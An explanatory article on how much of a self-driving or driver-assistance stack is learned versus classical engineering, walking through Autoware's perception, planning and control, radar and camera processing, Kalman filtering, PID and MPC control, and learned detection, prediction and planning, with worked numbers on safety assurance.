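# How much of a self-driving or driver-assistance system is learned, how much is classical engineering, and what the split means for safety assurance

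## What is a driving stack, and what does it mean for part of it to be learned?

A driving stack is all the software between a car's sensors and its steering, motor and brakes. Every self-driving car runs one, as does every car that steers or keeps its distance while a human watches the road. Some parts of a stack are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data. Others are older engineering: filters that estimate position and speed, feedback controllers, and rules that programmers wrote.

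The learned share of a driving stack varies widely. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) notes that several simple driver-assistance systems need no artificial intelligence, and describes today's typical automated car as a chain of separate modules, some of which contain AI. The most fully learned are end-to-end systems, which engineers train as a whole from sensor input to driving output. An early example is ALVINN, a small network from 1989 that turned a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a laser range image into a steering direction (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*).

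The split matters for safety because engineers can check a written rule against a requirement by reading it, but they mostly have to run a network on sample inputs to see how it behaves. How much this difference matters depends first on whether a human is still driving.

### Driver assistance and driverless systems

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts systems into six levels by how they divide the work of driving between the human and the system.

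| Level | Name | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | None to set |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and car together | Human | Human | Set conditions only |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Car | Human | Human | Set conditions only |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Car | Car | Human, who must stay ready | Set conditions only |
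| 4 | High driving automation | Car | Car | Car | Set conditions only |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Car | Car | Car | All conditions |

"Driver assistance", in the broad sense, covers Levels 1 and 2, and a driverless system is Level 4. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer features at several levels. The level depends on the roles the design gives the driver and the system, whatever they actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road during adaptive cruise control is still the driver. According to the summary chart from SAE (2021), this is true even of someone whose feet are off the pedals and who is not steering. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only briefly and does not take over the driving.

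The "set conditions" in the table are the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work, known as its operational design domain. To show that a system is safe in these conditions, a manufacturer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases have become central to regulation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft rules as organised around the safety case, in which a manufacturer shows that it has identified the hazards, reduced them and validated the system for its intended scope.

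### From the sensors to the brakes

Companies publish little about the software in the cars they sell, so the clearest worked example is Autoware, an open-source stack with public documentation. Suppose a car running Autoware is approaching a row of parked vehicles at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from between them.

Perception is the stage that turns sensor data into a description of the road and the road users on it. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, this stage receives images from cameras, a cloud of points from a LiDAR (a laser scanner) showing where its pulses bounced off something, and objects reported by a radar. It also receives the car's own position and motion, and a map of the lanes, from elsewhere in the stack.

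Perception begins with detection. Neural networks take in the images or the point cloud and output labelled boxes, in this case a small upright box labelled "pedestrian". A clustering routine that involves no training runs alongside them, grouping neighbouring points to detect objects without labelling them. Each detection covers a single instant, so a tracker has to link it to earlier ones. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* matches new boxes to known objects, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity with an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimation method.

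The next step is prediction, which Kapse treats as a separate stage and Autoware includes in perception. Prediction uses the tracked pedestrian and the map to compute where the person may go over the next few seconds, with a probability for each path. According to Autoware's interface description, the planner then receives a list of objects, each with a class, a shape and predicted paths.

The planner chooses the car's path and speed. In Autoware's default stack, it uses hand-written rules. Autoware's *Run Out* describes an optional module designed for exactly this event. The module sweeps the car's outline along its planned path and the pedestrian's outline along each predicted path, then calculates when each would enter and leave the area where the two overlap. If both would be there at the same time, give or take half a second, the module registers a collision. If it keeps registering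 a collision for 0.1 seconds, it can slow the car. After 0.5 seconds, it inserts a stop 2 metres before the predicted point of impact. If stopping there would require braking harder than 5 m/s², the module reports an error.

Those constants allow a rough calculation. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so the half-second wait costs 7 metres. Braking at 5 m/s² takes v²/2a = 13.9²/10, or about 19 metres, and the buffer adds 2. The module must therefore first register the collision about 28 metres ahead if the car is to stop within the limit. (The sum ignores delays in the sensors and brakes, which make matters worse, and the early slowdown, which helps.)

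The planner outputs a trajectory, which Autoware defines as a sequence of points in space with a velocity and an acceleration at each. The controller turns this trajectory into commands. In Autoware's *Control component design*, one algorithm computes the steering command, consisting of a target wheel angle and its rate of change. Another, a classic feedback loop, computes the speed command, consisting of a target velocity, acceleration and jerk. A gate then clips abnormal values, such as a sudden jump in steering, and an adapter uses a table to find how much brake gives the requested deceleration. Autoware assumes the vehicle came with anti-lock brakes and stability control, which operate at a lower level than this software.

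A mistake in one part of this chain can affect the parts after it. By default, the run-out module acts only on objects labelled as pedestrians, bicycles or motorcycles. If the networks fail to label the person and only the clustering routine reports an object, the module does not respond, and some other part of the stack has to stop the car. The module's rule is written in readable code, but whether it applies depends on a label from a network that can't be inspected in the same way.

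### Learned, classical and mixed parts

A learned component gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data during training. In practice, this means a neural network. A classical component follows equations, filters, controllers or rules that engineers wrote. In the pedestrian example, the detectors are learned, while the clustering, tracker, run-out rules and speed controller are classical. Many real parts don't fit neatly into either category.

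At each step, the Kalman filter in the tracker predicts where the pedestrian should be, then corrects the prediction with the new detection. In one dimension the correction is K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P/(P + R), P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the uncertainty of the detector. Another constant, Q, sets how fast P grows between measurements. Engineers wrote the equations, but someone still has to choose Q and R. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) compares several ways of choosing them: by hand, by calculating them from recorded errors, and by an automatic search for the values that give the best tracking score.

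Their results show that even a little fitting can make a filter overconfident. One version kept R at its measured value, searched only for Q, and scored 73.5 out of 100. When the search could set both, nineteen constants for each class of road user, the score rose to 73.8, but an index of how far the filter's real errors exceed its predicted errors went from about 20 to about 2,092. The search did not measure this index, and an overconfident filter is a hazard for any planner that relies on its uncertainty. The gain in score may also be overstated, because they tuned and scored on the same data. It still seems right to call such a filter classical, because the equations stay the same, each constant has a physical meaning, and the filter outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty, which is how Osterburg and colleagues could catch the problem. They remark that the consistency of fully learned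 trackers is hard to assess.

The adapter's brake table is similar. A calibration tool can fit it to driving data, but an engineer can still print the whole table and check that more brake always means more deceleration.

A second kind of mixture applies a hand-set threshold to a network's output. Autoware's LiDAR detector *lidar_centerpoint*, according to its documentation, ignores any object that its network scores below 0.4. Another Autoware detector applies score thresholds and removes duplicate boxes in ordinary code outside the network file, according to its model page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts trained networks. It is best to count the threshold as a classical part and the network as a learned one. Although the threshold is easy to read, judging its effect on safety requires data on how often the network scores real pedestrians below 0.4.

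Some networks are trained to imitate a classical algorithm. Suppose engineers have an optimiser that computes excellent trajectories but takes too long to run in a moving car. They can run it offline on a million situations and train a network to reproduce its answers quickly. The network is still a learned component, even though it imitates a classical algorithm. The optimiser can supply a correct answer for any test the engineers think of, but they cannot carry over a proof about the optimiser to the network, which may behave differently in situations that neither the training nor the tests included.

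### Parts that break and parts that are not good enough

When the car fails to brake for the pedestrian, the cause may be a malfunction, such as a broken camera cable, a faulty memory chip, or a line of code that does not do what its author specified. The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from such malfunctions. The car may also fail to brake even though every part worked as specified. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers these cases under the name "functional insufficiency".

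An insufficiency can lie in a system's performance or in its specification. A detector that gives a low score to a person half hidden by a van in low sun has reached the limit of its ability without being faulty. The standard calls the sun and the van the triggering condition. Autoware provides an example of an insufficiency in specification. Its detectors have a class for animals, but the run-out module's default list does not include it, so a deer that bolts across the road will not activate that module's rule, even though the module is working as written. Other modules may well stop the car.

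Both classical and learned parts can malfunction, and both can be insufficient. ISO singles out machine learning as an area where insufficiencies are particularly relevant, but a written rule can also be insufficient, as in the deer example, and a network can malfunction if the chip that runs it corrupts a number.

### Five ways to measure how much is learned

Autoware describes its default stack as "rule-based". The same page, Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, notes that many perception modules in that stack already use learned models. Both descriptions are fair, and which one sounds natural depends on what one counts. There are at least five candidates:

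- lines of code, meaning the share of the source code that belongs to learned parts;
- the number of trained models;
- computing time, meaning the share of the car's processing that goes to running networks;
- authority over the car's motion, meaning how far a network's output decides where the car goes, and whether another part can overrule it;
- the share of the safety argument, meaning how many claims in the safety case stand or fall with evidence about a network.

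In hypothetical car A, a single network turns camera images into a trajectory. A separate, hand-written runtime checker tests each trajectory before the car follows it and replaces about 2 in 100. In hypothetical car B, nine networks find and label objects, and a hand-written planner chooses every trajectory.

| Measure | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Code belonging to learned parts | 2,000 of 200,000 lines (1%) | 20,000 of 200,000 lines (10%) |
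| Trained models | 1 | 9 |
| Computing time spent on networks | 60% | 80% |
| Trajectories that a network chooses | 98% | 0% |
| Safety claims that rest on evidence about a network | 5 of 20 (25%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Car B is more learned by four of the measures, but by authority car A is almost entirely learned and car B is not learned at all. The figures are also less reliable than they look. Counting lines of code mostly misses a network, because its behaviour depends on millions of fitted numbers that are not code. Merging car B's nine networks into one would reduce the number of models without making the car any more classical. Car B's zero for authority understates the networks' influence, since its planner will not brake for a pedestrian they missed. Car A's 25% holds only if its checker can catch the network's bad trajectories, which requires the checker to detect the pedestrian independently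 of the network.

The last two measures matter most for safety, because whether the car crashes depends on what controls its motion, and any confidence in its safety depends on which parts of the system the evidence covers.

### Reading a rule and sampling a network

Engineers can assess the run-out module's behaviour by reading its rules and constants. From the constants, anyone can work out the 28 metres and check whether a given road offers that much clear view. The module also has a default setting that discards a predicted collision if the car would reach the overlap first and could not stop before it when braking at 5 m/s². This may or may not be sensible, since braking halfway might leave the car standing in the pedestrian's path. Engineers can debate the rule before the car is driven, and if they change it, they know what they have changed.

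The detector has no such line, so engineers run it on images of pedestrians and count the misses. One Autoware detector takes camera images of 1440 by 1080 pixels, over 1.5 million pixels each, so there are far too many possible images to test them all. The tests therefore give only a statistical estimate, which is good for situations that resemble the test set and uncertain for the rest. According to Autoware's architecture page, this problem is worse for a single network that does all the driving, because there is no intermediate list of objects to check.

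The contrast between learned and classical code is easy to overstate. Autoware's tracker alone has several tables of 64 hand-set limits each, and probably no one can predict from reading them how they interact in dense traffic. Engineers also test classical code on a sample of situations, though they have more to rely on for situations the sample doesn't cover.

Ullrich and colleagues require that an AI component in a driverless car either never make an error or have a monitor that detects its errors and intervenes in time. They also see promise in checking modules one at a time, provided the interfaces between them stay fixed. But they expect this method to reach its limits as prediction and planning come to depend on each other, because each module may then pass on permissible values while the loop they form still fails.

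## Which parts still run on classical signal processing and control, and how do they work?

Driving systems use classical engineering mostly at the two ends of the stack. At the front, signal processing turns radio echoes and light into data that a network can use, and at the back, controllers turn a planned trajectory into wheel angles and brake pressure. In between, filters track the positions of the car and the vehicles around it. Engineers can prove a good deal about these parts, but each proof depends on assumptions about noise, tyres or timing that sometimes fail on real roads.

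### Radar

Most car radars transmit chirps, which are short bursts whose frequency climbs steadily. Aydogdu, Carvajal and colleagues (2019), in *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving*, use the example of a 77 GHz radar whose frequency climbs by 1 GHz in 20 microseconds. An echo from a pedestrian 28 metres ahead arrives 0.19 microseconds after the radar sent it, and by then the outgoing frequency is higher. The receiver mixes the two signals, which produces a tone at the difference between them:

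f = 2RB / cT

Here R is the distance, B the bandwidth of the chirp, T its duration and c the speed of light. For the pedestrian, f is about 9.3 MHz. An object twice as far away produces a tone at twice the frequency.

A Fourier transform splits a signal into the frequencies it contains, so applying one to a single chirp gives a peak for each distance at which something reflects. A second transform, across several hundred chirps, measures speed. If the car closes on the pedestrian at 50 km/h, the motion shifts the tone by only about 7 kHz, too little to notice within 20 microseconds, but the tone's phase advances by about a seventh of a cycle from each chirp to the next, which the second transform detects.

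Two objects moving at the same speed show up as separate peaks if their distances differ by at least c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. With 1 GHz of bandwidth, that is 3×10⁸ / (2×10⁹) = 0.15 metres, or 15 cm. The smallest speed difference the radar can separate is λ/2KT, where λ is the wavelength, K the number of chirps and T the time per chirp. With 512 chirps, this is about 0.2 m/s. Engineers can calculate both figures before building the radar. Texas Instruments' *Understanding Range and Angular Resolution in mmWave Radar Devices* (2025) warns that range resolution is the gap at which a radar can tell two objects apart, not its error in placing a single object.

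After the transforms, the radar has a grid of cells, each holding the power received from one distance at one speed. It reports a pedestrian only if the power in a cell exceeds a threshold. The usual way to set that threshold is to keep a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR). In its simplest form, this method averages the power in N neighbouring cells and multiplies the average by N(p^(−1/N) − 1), where p is the false-alarm probability that engineers accept for each cell. With 16 neighbours and p at 1 in 10,000, the multiplier is about 12.5, so a cell counts as a detection only if it holds about 12.5 times the local average. On a 512 by 512 grid, that still allows about 26 false detections per scan, which is one reason a tracking filter comes next.

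The false-alarm rate is exact if the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all the cells involved. A lorry parked beside the pedestrian breaks this assumption. Its echo raises the local average, which raises the threshold, and the pedestrian's weaker echo may then fall below that threshold. *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026) mentions nearby vehicles, clutter and echoes that bounce off several surfaces as conditions that make it hard to separate real objects from noise.

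Radars on other cars can also interfere. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because it travels out and back, while a signal straight from another radar travels one way and weakens with the square. Using Aydogdu and colleagues' formulas, the signal from a radar 50 metres away is about 30,000 times stronger than the echo from an object at the same distance with a radar cross-section of 1 m². If the other radar uses the same chirp, it produces a ghost object, which the CFAR calculation can't reject because it clears the threshold like a real object. If its chirp is very different, it raises the noise floor and can hide pedestrians and cyclists. In 2019, Aydogdu and colleagues thought drivers were unlikely to notice these effects yet, but expected them to get worse as cars carried more radars.

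Neural networks have begun to replace classical processing in choosing which radar cells to keep. In *STAR*, Song, Paek and Kong (2026) used a public dataset whose radar frames have about 65 million cells each. Conventional processing reduces a frame to about 18,000 points. They trained a network to pick 8,192 instead, rewarding it for selections that helped detectors find vehicles, and then retrained six existing detectors on each kind of input. The network's selections raised average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, by a mean of about 4.8 points. One detector's score for saloon cars rose from 58.4 to 66.3, while another's score for buses and lorries, on a stricter measure, fell from 21.6 to 17.1.

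These are real gains, but the tests covered only saloons, buses and lorries, so they do not show how the network handles the weak echo of a pedestrian. The network also has no formula for its false-alarm rate. One advantage for assurance is that it always outputs 8,192 points, which gives the detector after it a steadier workload than conventional processing, where the count varies by thousands from frame to frame. In an empty scene, however, the network makes up that number with background points, which sometimes form wall-like clumps at the edge of the area it covers.

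Song and colleagues start from data that has already been through the Fourier transforms. *Enhanced 3D Object Detection via Diverse Feature Representations of 4D Radar Tensor* (2025) describes two research networks, ADCNet and T-FFTRadNet, that instead take the radar's raw samples and replace the fixed transform with a learnable version. Song and colleagues note that raw samples take far more memory and computation than a list of points.

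### Cameras

A camera image also goes through substantial processing before a network receives it. The first step is to set the exposure using feedback from earlier images. If the last image was too dark, the camera lengthens the exposure or raises the gain. In openpilot, comma's open-source driver-assistance software, the service that runs the cameras also handles exposure and focus, according to the company's post *How Does openpilot Work?*. At 50 km/h a car moves 28 cm during a 20-millisecond exposure, which blurs anything close by. A 1-millisecond exposure cuts this to 1.4 cm but collects a twentieth of the light. Engineers can limit the blur by capping the exposure time, but then they can't guarantee that a night image will be bright enough.

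The next step is to reconstruct colour. Most colour sensors have a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, so each pixel measures only one of the three colours. Demosaicing estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished image are interpolated. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists the other usual steps, including white balance, noise removal, sharpening and gamma correction (a curve that brightens the darker tones). Engineers designed this pipeline for human viewers, and its small losses can add up and hurt a detector's performance.

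Calibration relates each pixel to a direction in the world. Owners of openpilot devices stick them to the windscreen at slightly different angles, so the software warps each image to line up with the car before passing it to the driving network. Small calibration errors can cause large errors in estimated distance. If a camera sits 1.3 metres above a flat road and a pedestrian stands 28 metres ahead, the pedestrian's feet appear 2.7 degrees below the horizon. With a calibration error of one degree, software that infers distance from this angle could measure it as 1.7 degrees and put the pedestrian at 45 metres. Engineers can use the same geometry to work out how accurate the calibration must be, as long as the road is flat.

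The case for replacing the image pipeline with a network is weaker than the case in radar. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) cites an early finding by Buckler and colleagues that only demosaicing and gamma correction are critical for image classification. It also cites a 2024 method by Lu and Murmann that replaces the whole pipeline with a simpler, unlearned one and classifies images surprisingly well. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing steps rather than learning them. *ILLRAW* (2026) reports that detectors often perform poorly on raw images because few are designed for them, and *FreqAdapt* notes that networks that replace the pipeline are often too demanding for small computers.

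### State estimation

The Kalman filter that tracks the pedestrian also updates its own uncertainty at every step. In one dimension, predicting moves the old estimate x forward and increases its variance P:

x⁻ = x + vΔt, P⁻ = P + Q

Correcting the prediction with a measurement z, whose variance is R, lowers P again:

K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R), x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻), P = (1 − K)P⁻

Suppose the filter predicts that a pedestrian is 30 metres away, with a variance of 4, and the detector measures 28 metres, with a variance of 1. The gain K is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the filter moves its estimate 80% of the way towards the measurement, to 28.4 metres. The new variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the measurement.

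The formulas for the variance do not use the readings, so an engineer can calculate the variance before the car moves. If Q is 0.2, the variance falls to 0.5 at the next update and eventually settles near 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. If the motion is linear and the errors are independent, average zero and have the stated variances, no other linear method has a smaller mean squared error.

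Those conditions are hard to meet when the measurements come from a neural network. If a detector places every pedestrian one metre too far away, the filter's estimate settles one metre too far away while its stated uncertainty stays at 0.6 metres. A detector's errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a van that hides someone's legs in one image usually hides them in the next. The filter's mathematics is classical, but it applies here only as far as engineers know the error statistics of a learned component. Filters that handle curved motion, such as the extended Kalman filter in Autoware's tracker, also replace the curve with a straight line at each step, so the optimality result holds only approximately.

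The car uses similar methods to locate itself. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation many times a second, but its errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² puts the estimated position off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds. Satellite positioning is noisier from moment to moment but does not drift in this way, so it can correct the accumulated error, as *Moving Forward* (Wang, Maleki and colleagues, 2024) describes. According to comma, an earlier version of openpilot ran one Kalman filter for the car's position, orientation and speed, and another for quantities such as tyre stiffness and steering offset, which change over a car's life or even during a drive.

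### Speed control

PID control, the usual method for holding a speed, computes a command u from the error e between the target speed and the actual one:

u = k₁e + k₂∫e dt + k₃ de/dt

The proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term to errors that persist, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. On a 5% climb, gravity slows a car by about 0.5 m/s². With the proportional gain k₁ at 1 per second and no other terms, the car would settle 0.5 m/s below its target, because only an error of that size produces enough acceleration to offset gravity. The integral term grows until it supplies that acceleration by itself. Autoware's *Velocity Controller* also corrects for the slope directly.

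Delay usually makes such a loop unstable. If the car delivers exactly the commanded acceleration, but 0.3 seconds late, a purely proportional controller remains stable as long as k₁ × 0.3 is below π/2. With k₁ at 1, the gain could rise about fivefold, or the delay could grow to about 1.6 seconds, before the speed began to oscillate more and more widely. These stability margins are easier to check than most claims about a driving stack, but they assume a known delay and a linear response. Autoware can use only fixed delays, which engineers set in advance, and it applies the same delay to the accelerator and the brake. openpilot now estimates its steering delay on the road, and comma expects this to make steering more accurate on some cars, according to *openpilot 0.10*.

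Practical controllers also have limits missing from the simple formula. Autoware's *PID (Trajectory Follower)* caps each of the three terms and stops the integral from accumulating while the car is stationary. Otherwise, the integral could build up a large command at a red light and make the car lurch forward afterward. The loop is no longer linear when a cap is active, so engineers need a separate argument or test for those moments.

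### Steering by repeated optimisation

For steering, Autoware by default uses model predictive control (MPC). Many times a second, the controller predicts where the car would go under different steering commands and finds the best sequence. It then applies only the first command and starts again from the car's new position. On a straight road, the model in Autoware's *MPC Algorithm* reduces to this:

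eₖ₊₁ = eₖ + vθₖΔt

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + (v/L)δₖΔt

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + (uₖ − δₖ)Δt/τ

Here e is the distance from the path, θ the heading error, δ the actual wheel angle and u the commanded one, while v is the speed, L the wheelbase and τ the lag of the steering. The controller chooses the commands that minimise a cost J, added up over all the steps k:

J = Σ [a·eₖ² + b·θₖ² + c·(uₖ − rₖ)² + d·(δₖ₊₁ − δₖ)²]

subject to

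u_min ≤ uₖ ≤ u_max and |uₖ₊₁ − uₖ| ≤ s·Δt

The weight a penalises distance from the path, b penalises pointing away from the path's direction, c penalises deviating from the wheel angle r needed to follow the road's curvature, and d penalises quick wheel movements. The constraints limit the wheel angle, for instance to 30 degrees either way, and its rate of change s. Because the cost is quadratic and convex and the constraints are linear, standard solvers can reliably find the best answer overall, rather than one that is only better than its neighbours.

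The software does not always solve the problem in this form. *MPC Lateral Controller*, which documents an older version of Autoware's controller, gives a prediction horizon of 70 steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 78 metres at 40 km/h. The default solver leaves out the constraints, so any steering limit has to be applied by clipping the command afterwards. The optimiser's prediction was for the unclipped command and no longer holds once the command is clipped. A proof about the algorithm therefore covers the car only if the car runs that algorithm with the settings the proof assumes.

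Engineers can also bound the tracking error. Suppose that in each cycle the controller reduces the car's distance from its path to 90% of its previous value, while wind and bumps add at most 2 cm. If the error starts below 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 cm, it will stay below 20 cm. The same older version of Autoware has a cruder safeguard that stops the car if it is more than 5 metres off its path or has turned more than 90 degrees away from it. Five metres is wider than a traffic lane, so this check can catch a gross failure but does little to keep the car in its lane. Autoware now has a separate checker for lane departure.

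The most important assumption in the model above is probably that the tyres have enough grip for the wheels to roll exactly where they point. Taking a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 50 km/h requires 3.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Dry asphalt can supply roughly 8 m/s², and ice perhaps 1 m/s², but the model predicts the same path on both surfaces. A more realistic model must at least include the tyres, according to Autoware's *Controller design*, and it needs the car's sideways speed and rate of turn in real time. Even then, the control system often cannot estimate how much grip is left until the car has used most of it.

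Engineers have to check separately that the controller finishes each calculation in time. comma described openpilot's control loop as running 100 times a second, which leaves 10 milliseconds for each cycle. A calculation of fixed size takes a fixed number of operations, so engineers can work out its worst-case running time on a given processor. Solvers that handle constraints usually repeat a step until the answer is good enough, so they need a limit on repetitions and a fallback command for when they reach it. The timing analysis also assumes that other software, such as a neural network on the same chip, cannot delay the controller by using the shared memory.

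### Learned vehicle models

Learning has entered control mostly through the vehicle model, while the optimiser that uses the model has stayed in place. *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless* (2026) tests a new vehicle model on a driverless car built for student racing competitions. Its prediction error was 57% lower than that of a purely physical model and 32% lower than that of a physical model corrected by a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to data and estimates the uncertainty of the fit. comma has gone further and dropped MPC for steering in openpilot.

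An ordinary car would probably gain less, because racing cars run close to the limit of their grip, where simple physics models are least accurate. The version with the Gaussian process also improved markedly only from the second lap onwards, and ordinary cars don't drive repeated laps of a circuit.

*Nonplanar Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds a Gaussian process to a model that assumes flat ground and tests the combination on tracks that are not flat. The car stayed closer to its path. Each calculation generally took no more than 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough to be practical but is not a worst-case bound.

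Simulated results also need careful interpretation. *CAPE* (2026) compares controllers on simulated cars whose motion comes from learned models, and an MPC controller may use the same model to make its predictions. Its predictions are then automatically correct, which would never happen with a real car. *CAPE* includes separate tests to isolate the effect of the controller's own model.

Engineers can add a learned correction without giving up the analysis. In *Data-Driven Lyapunov-Based Model Predictive Control for Improved Trajectory Tracking*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the difference between a vehicle model and the real vehicle, and put it inside a controller designed to keep the vehicle stable. The Lyapunov function in the title is a quantity similar to energy, and if the controller makes it fall at every step, the errors shrink towards zero. It is simpler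 to limit the network's correction to a narrow range and treat it as one more disturbance, like the wind in the 20 cm example. The bound then holds whatever the network outputs, although a wider range gives a looser bound.

Autoware also has an MPC with a trainable model, but lists the controller as experimental. Users have to record drives and train the model before they can use it, according to Autoware's *Smart MPC Trajectory Follower*.

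### Power steering, brakes and watchdogs

The stack sends its commands to steering and braking units that usually run their own software. Suppliers publish little of this software, so outsiders know the textbook design better than the code in any particular car.

In electric power steering, a sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel and a motor adds to that effort. Driver-assistance software can also command torque from this motor. How sharply the car turns for a given torque depends on its speed, its tyres, the slope of the road and the power-steering unit itself. In 2023, comma published measurements from about 12,500 hours of driving as *commaSteeringControl* to help people model this relationship. By then, openpilot was already fitting a straight line relating torque to sideways acceleration as the car drove, with an allowance for friction. As with Autoware's brake table,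 an engineer can read the fitted numbers and reject absurd ones.

The dataset's notes also show why a straight line is only an approximation. On many cars the power-steering unit smooths the command before acting on it, and on a few models a different firmware version changes the steering dramatically. A stability margin that engineers calculated with one version may therefore no longer hold after the supplier updates the firmware. comma asks that any better method be simple, fast and reliable, and suggests small neural networks as candidates.

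Anti-lock brakes release a wheel that is about to lock, so that it keeps turning and the car can still steer. Stability control compares how fast the car should be turning with how fast it is turning. With the front wheels at 3 degrees and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, a car at 50 km/h should turn at about 15 degrees a second. If the sensor measures only 8, the front tyres are sliding, and the system can brake the inside rear wheel to pull the car round. Both systems make better use of the available grip but cannot increase it. On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, a car at 50 km/h still needs about 97 metres to stop.

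Autoware leaves events that are too fast or too unusual for a human driver to these two systems, such as a skid that starts when the tyres on one side slip. Autoware can operate without them only in cases such as low-speed driving in a controlled setting.

A human driver can still press the pedal if the electronic braking fails, but a driverless car needs a second way to brake. If each of two braking channels fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if just 1% of failures affect both channels, perhaps because they share a power supply, both fail about once in a million hours. The calculation is therefore of little use without evidence that the channels are separate. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware failures of this kind.

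A watchdog is an independent timer that detects when a computer has stopped responding. The control software has to reset it at regular intervals. If 50 milliseconds pass without a reset, the watchdog can restart the processor or hand over to a backup. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres in that time. Engineers can prove how quickly the watchdog will react, assuming that it has its own clock and that whatever froze the processor has not also disabled the backup. More complex watchdogs also check that the software has completed its steps in the right order. Even these will miss a wrong steering angle if the software computes it on time and in the right order.

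## What do the learned parts do, and why were they not written by hand?

Neural networks find and label what is around the car, predict what other road users will do and, in a growing number of systems, choose the car's path. Engineers train networks for these jobs because nobody has managed to write rules that do them well enough. But a network trained to imitate human drivers also learns their bad habits, which engineers can't remove by deleting a line of code.

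### Detection and scene representation

To train a neural network to detect objects, engineers give it images in which the objects are already labeled and compute a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the labels. They then calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough adjustments, the network usually labels new images well too, provided they resemble the training images.

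*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes a detector from Mobileye, the driver-assistance supplier where they are chief executive and chief technology officer. The detector takes 32 camera images, which differ in direction, time and resolution, and outputs a list of objects with the position, velocity, size and type of each. It is trained to make the correct list as probable as possible, given the images.

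The number of possible lists is enormous. If an image contains four vehicles and the network has to place two corners of a box around each, it must output 16 coordinates. With 100 possible values for each coordinate, there are 100¹⁶, or 10³², possible answers. The network avoids scoring them all by producing one number at a time, using the chain rule of probability:

P(y₁, …, y₁₆ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y₁₆ | y₁, …, y₁₅, x)

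Here x is the image and the y's are the coordinates. The network now chooses among 100 values, 16 times. This form also handles ambiguity. A lorry with a trailer might count as one object or two, and the network can give each interpretation its own probability instead of blending them into a box that fits neither.

Labels are expensive, so Mobileye has offline software produce many of them from recorded drives. This is easier than detecting objects live, because the software can look ahead in the recording. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van and comes out a second later, the software can work out where she was in between.

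A list of boxes leaves out much of the scene. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main alternatives. A bird's-eye-view grid combines all the cameras into one map seen from above, and an occupancy grid marks which parts of the space around the car are full. Grids take a lot of computation, while lists of objects take less but may miss small or unusual obstacles. Some systems instead describe each object by a vector, a row of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. Such a vector might capture which way a pedestrian's head is turned, but an engineer can't tell that just by looking at the numbers.

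### Prediction

A prediction network learns from maps and recorded movements. Nobody has to label this data, because each recording already contains what happened next. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the path the person actually took. If the network gives a pedestrian a 20% chance of stepping into the road and she does, the loss is 1.6. At 80%, the loss would be 0.2.

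Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents Waymo's MotionLM, which treats short movements as words and a path as a sentence. It predicts the next movement much as a chatbot predicts the next word. A hand-written rule for the same job might assume that everyone carries on at their present speed. That works for a car on a motorway but fails for a pedestrian at the kerb, because it predicts that someone standing still will never move.

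### Planning by imitation

A planner can learn by copying human drivers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the training objective as

minimise (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

where oᵢ is what the car observed at moment i, yᵢ is what the human driver did next, π is the planner and L is the loss, for example the squared distance between the two trajectories.

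*Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) describes a learned planner used on public roads. A single network took a map and the output of the perception software and produced the trajectory. Early versions crossed the lane boundary in turns and left the road. The team suspected that the training data contained too few turns, whereas with a hand-written planner they would have looked for a faulty rule. After they added more turns to the data, the car kept to its lane.

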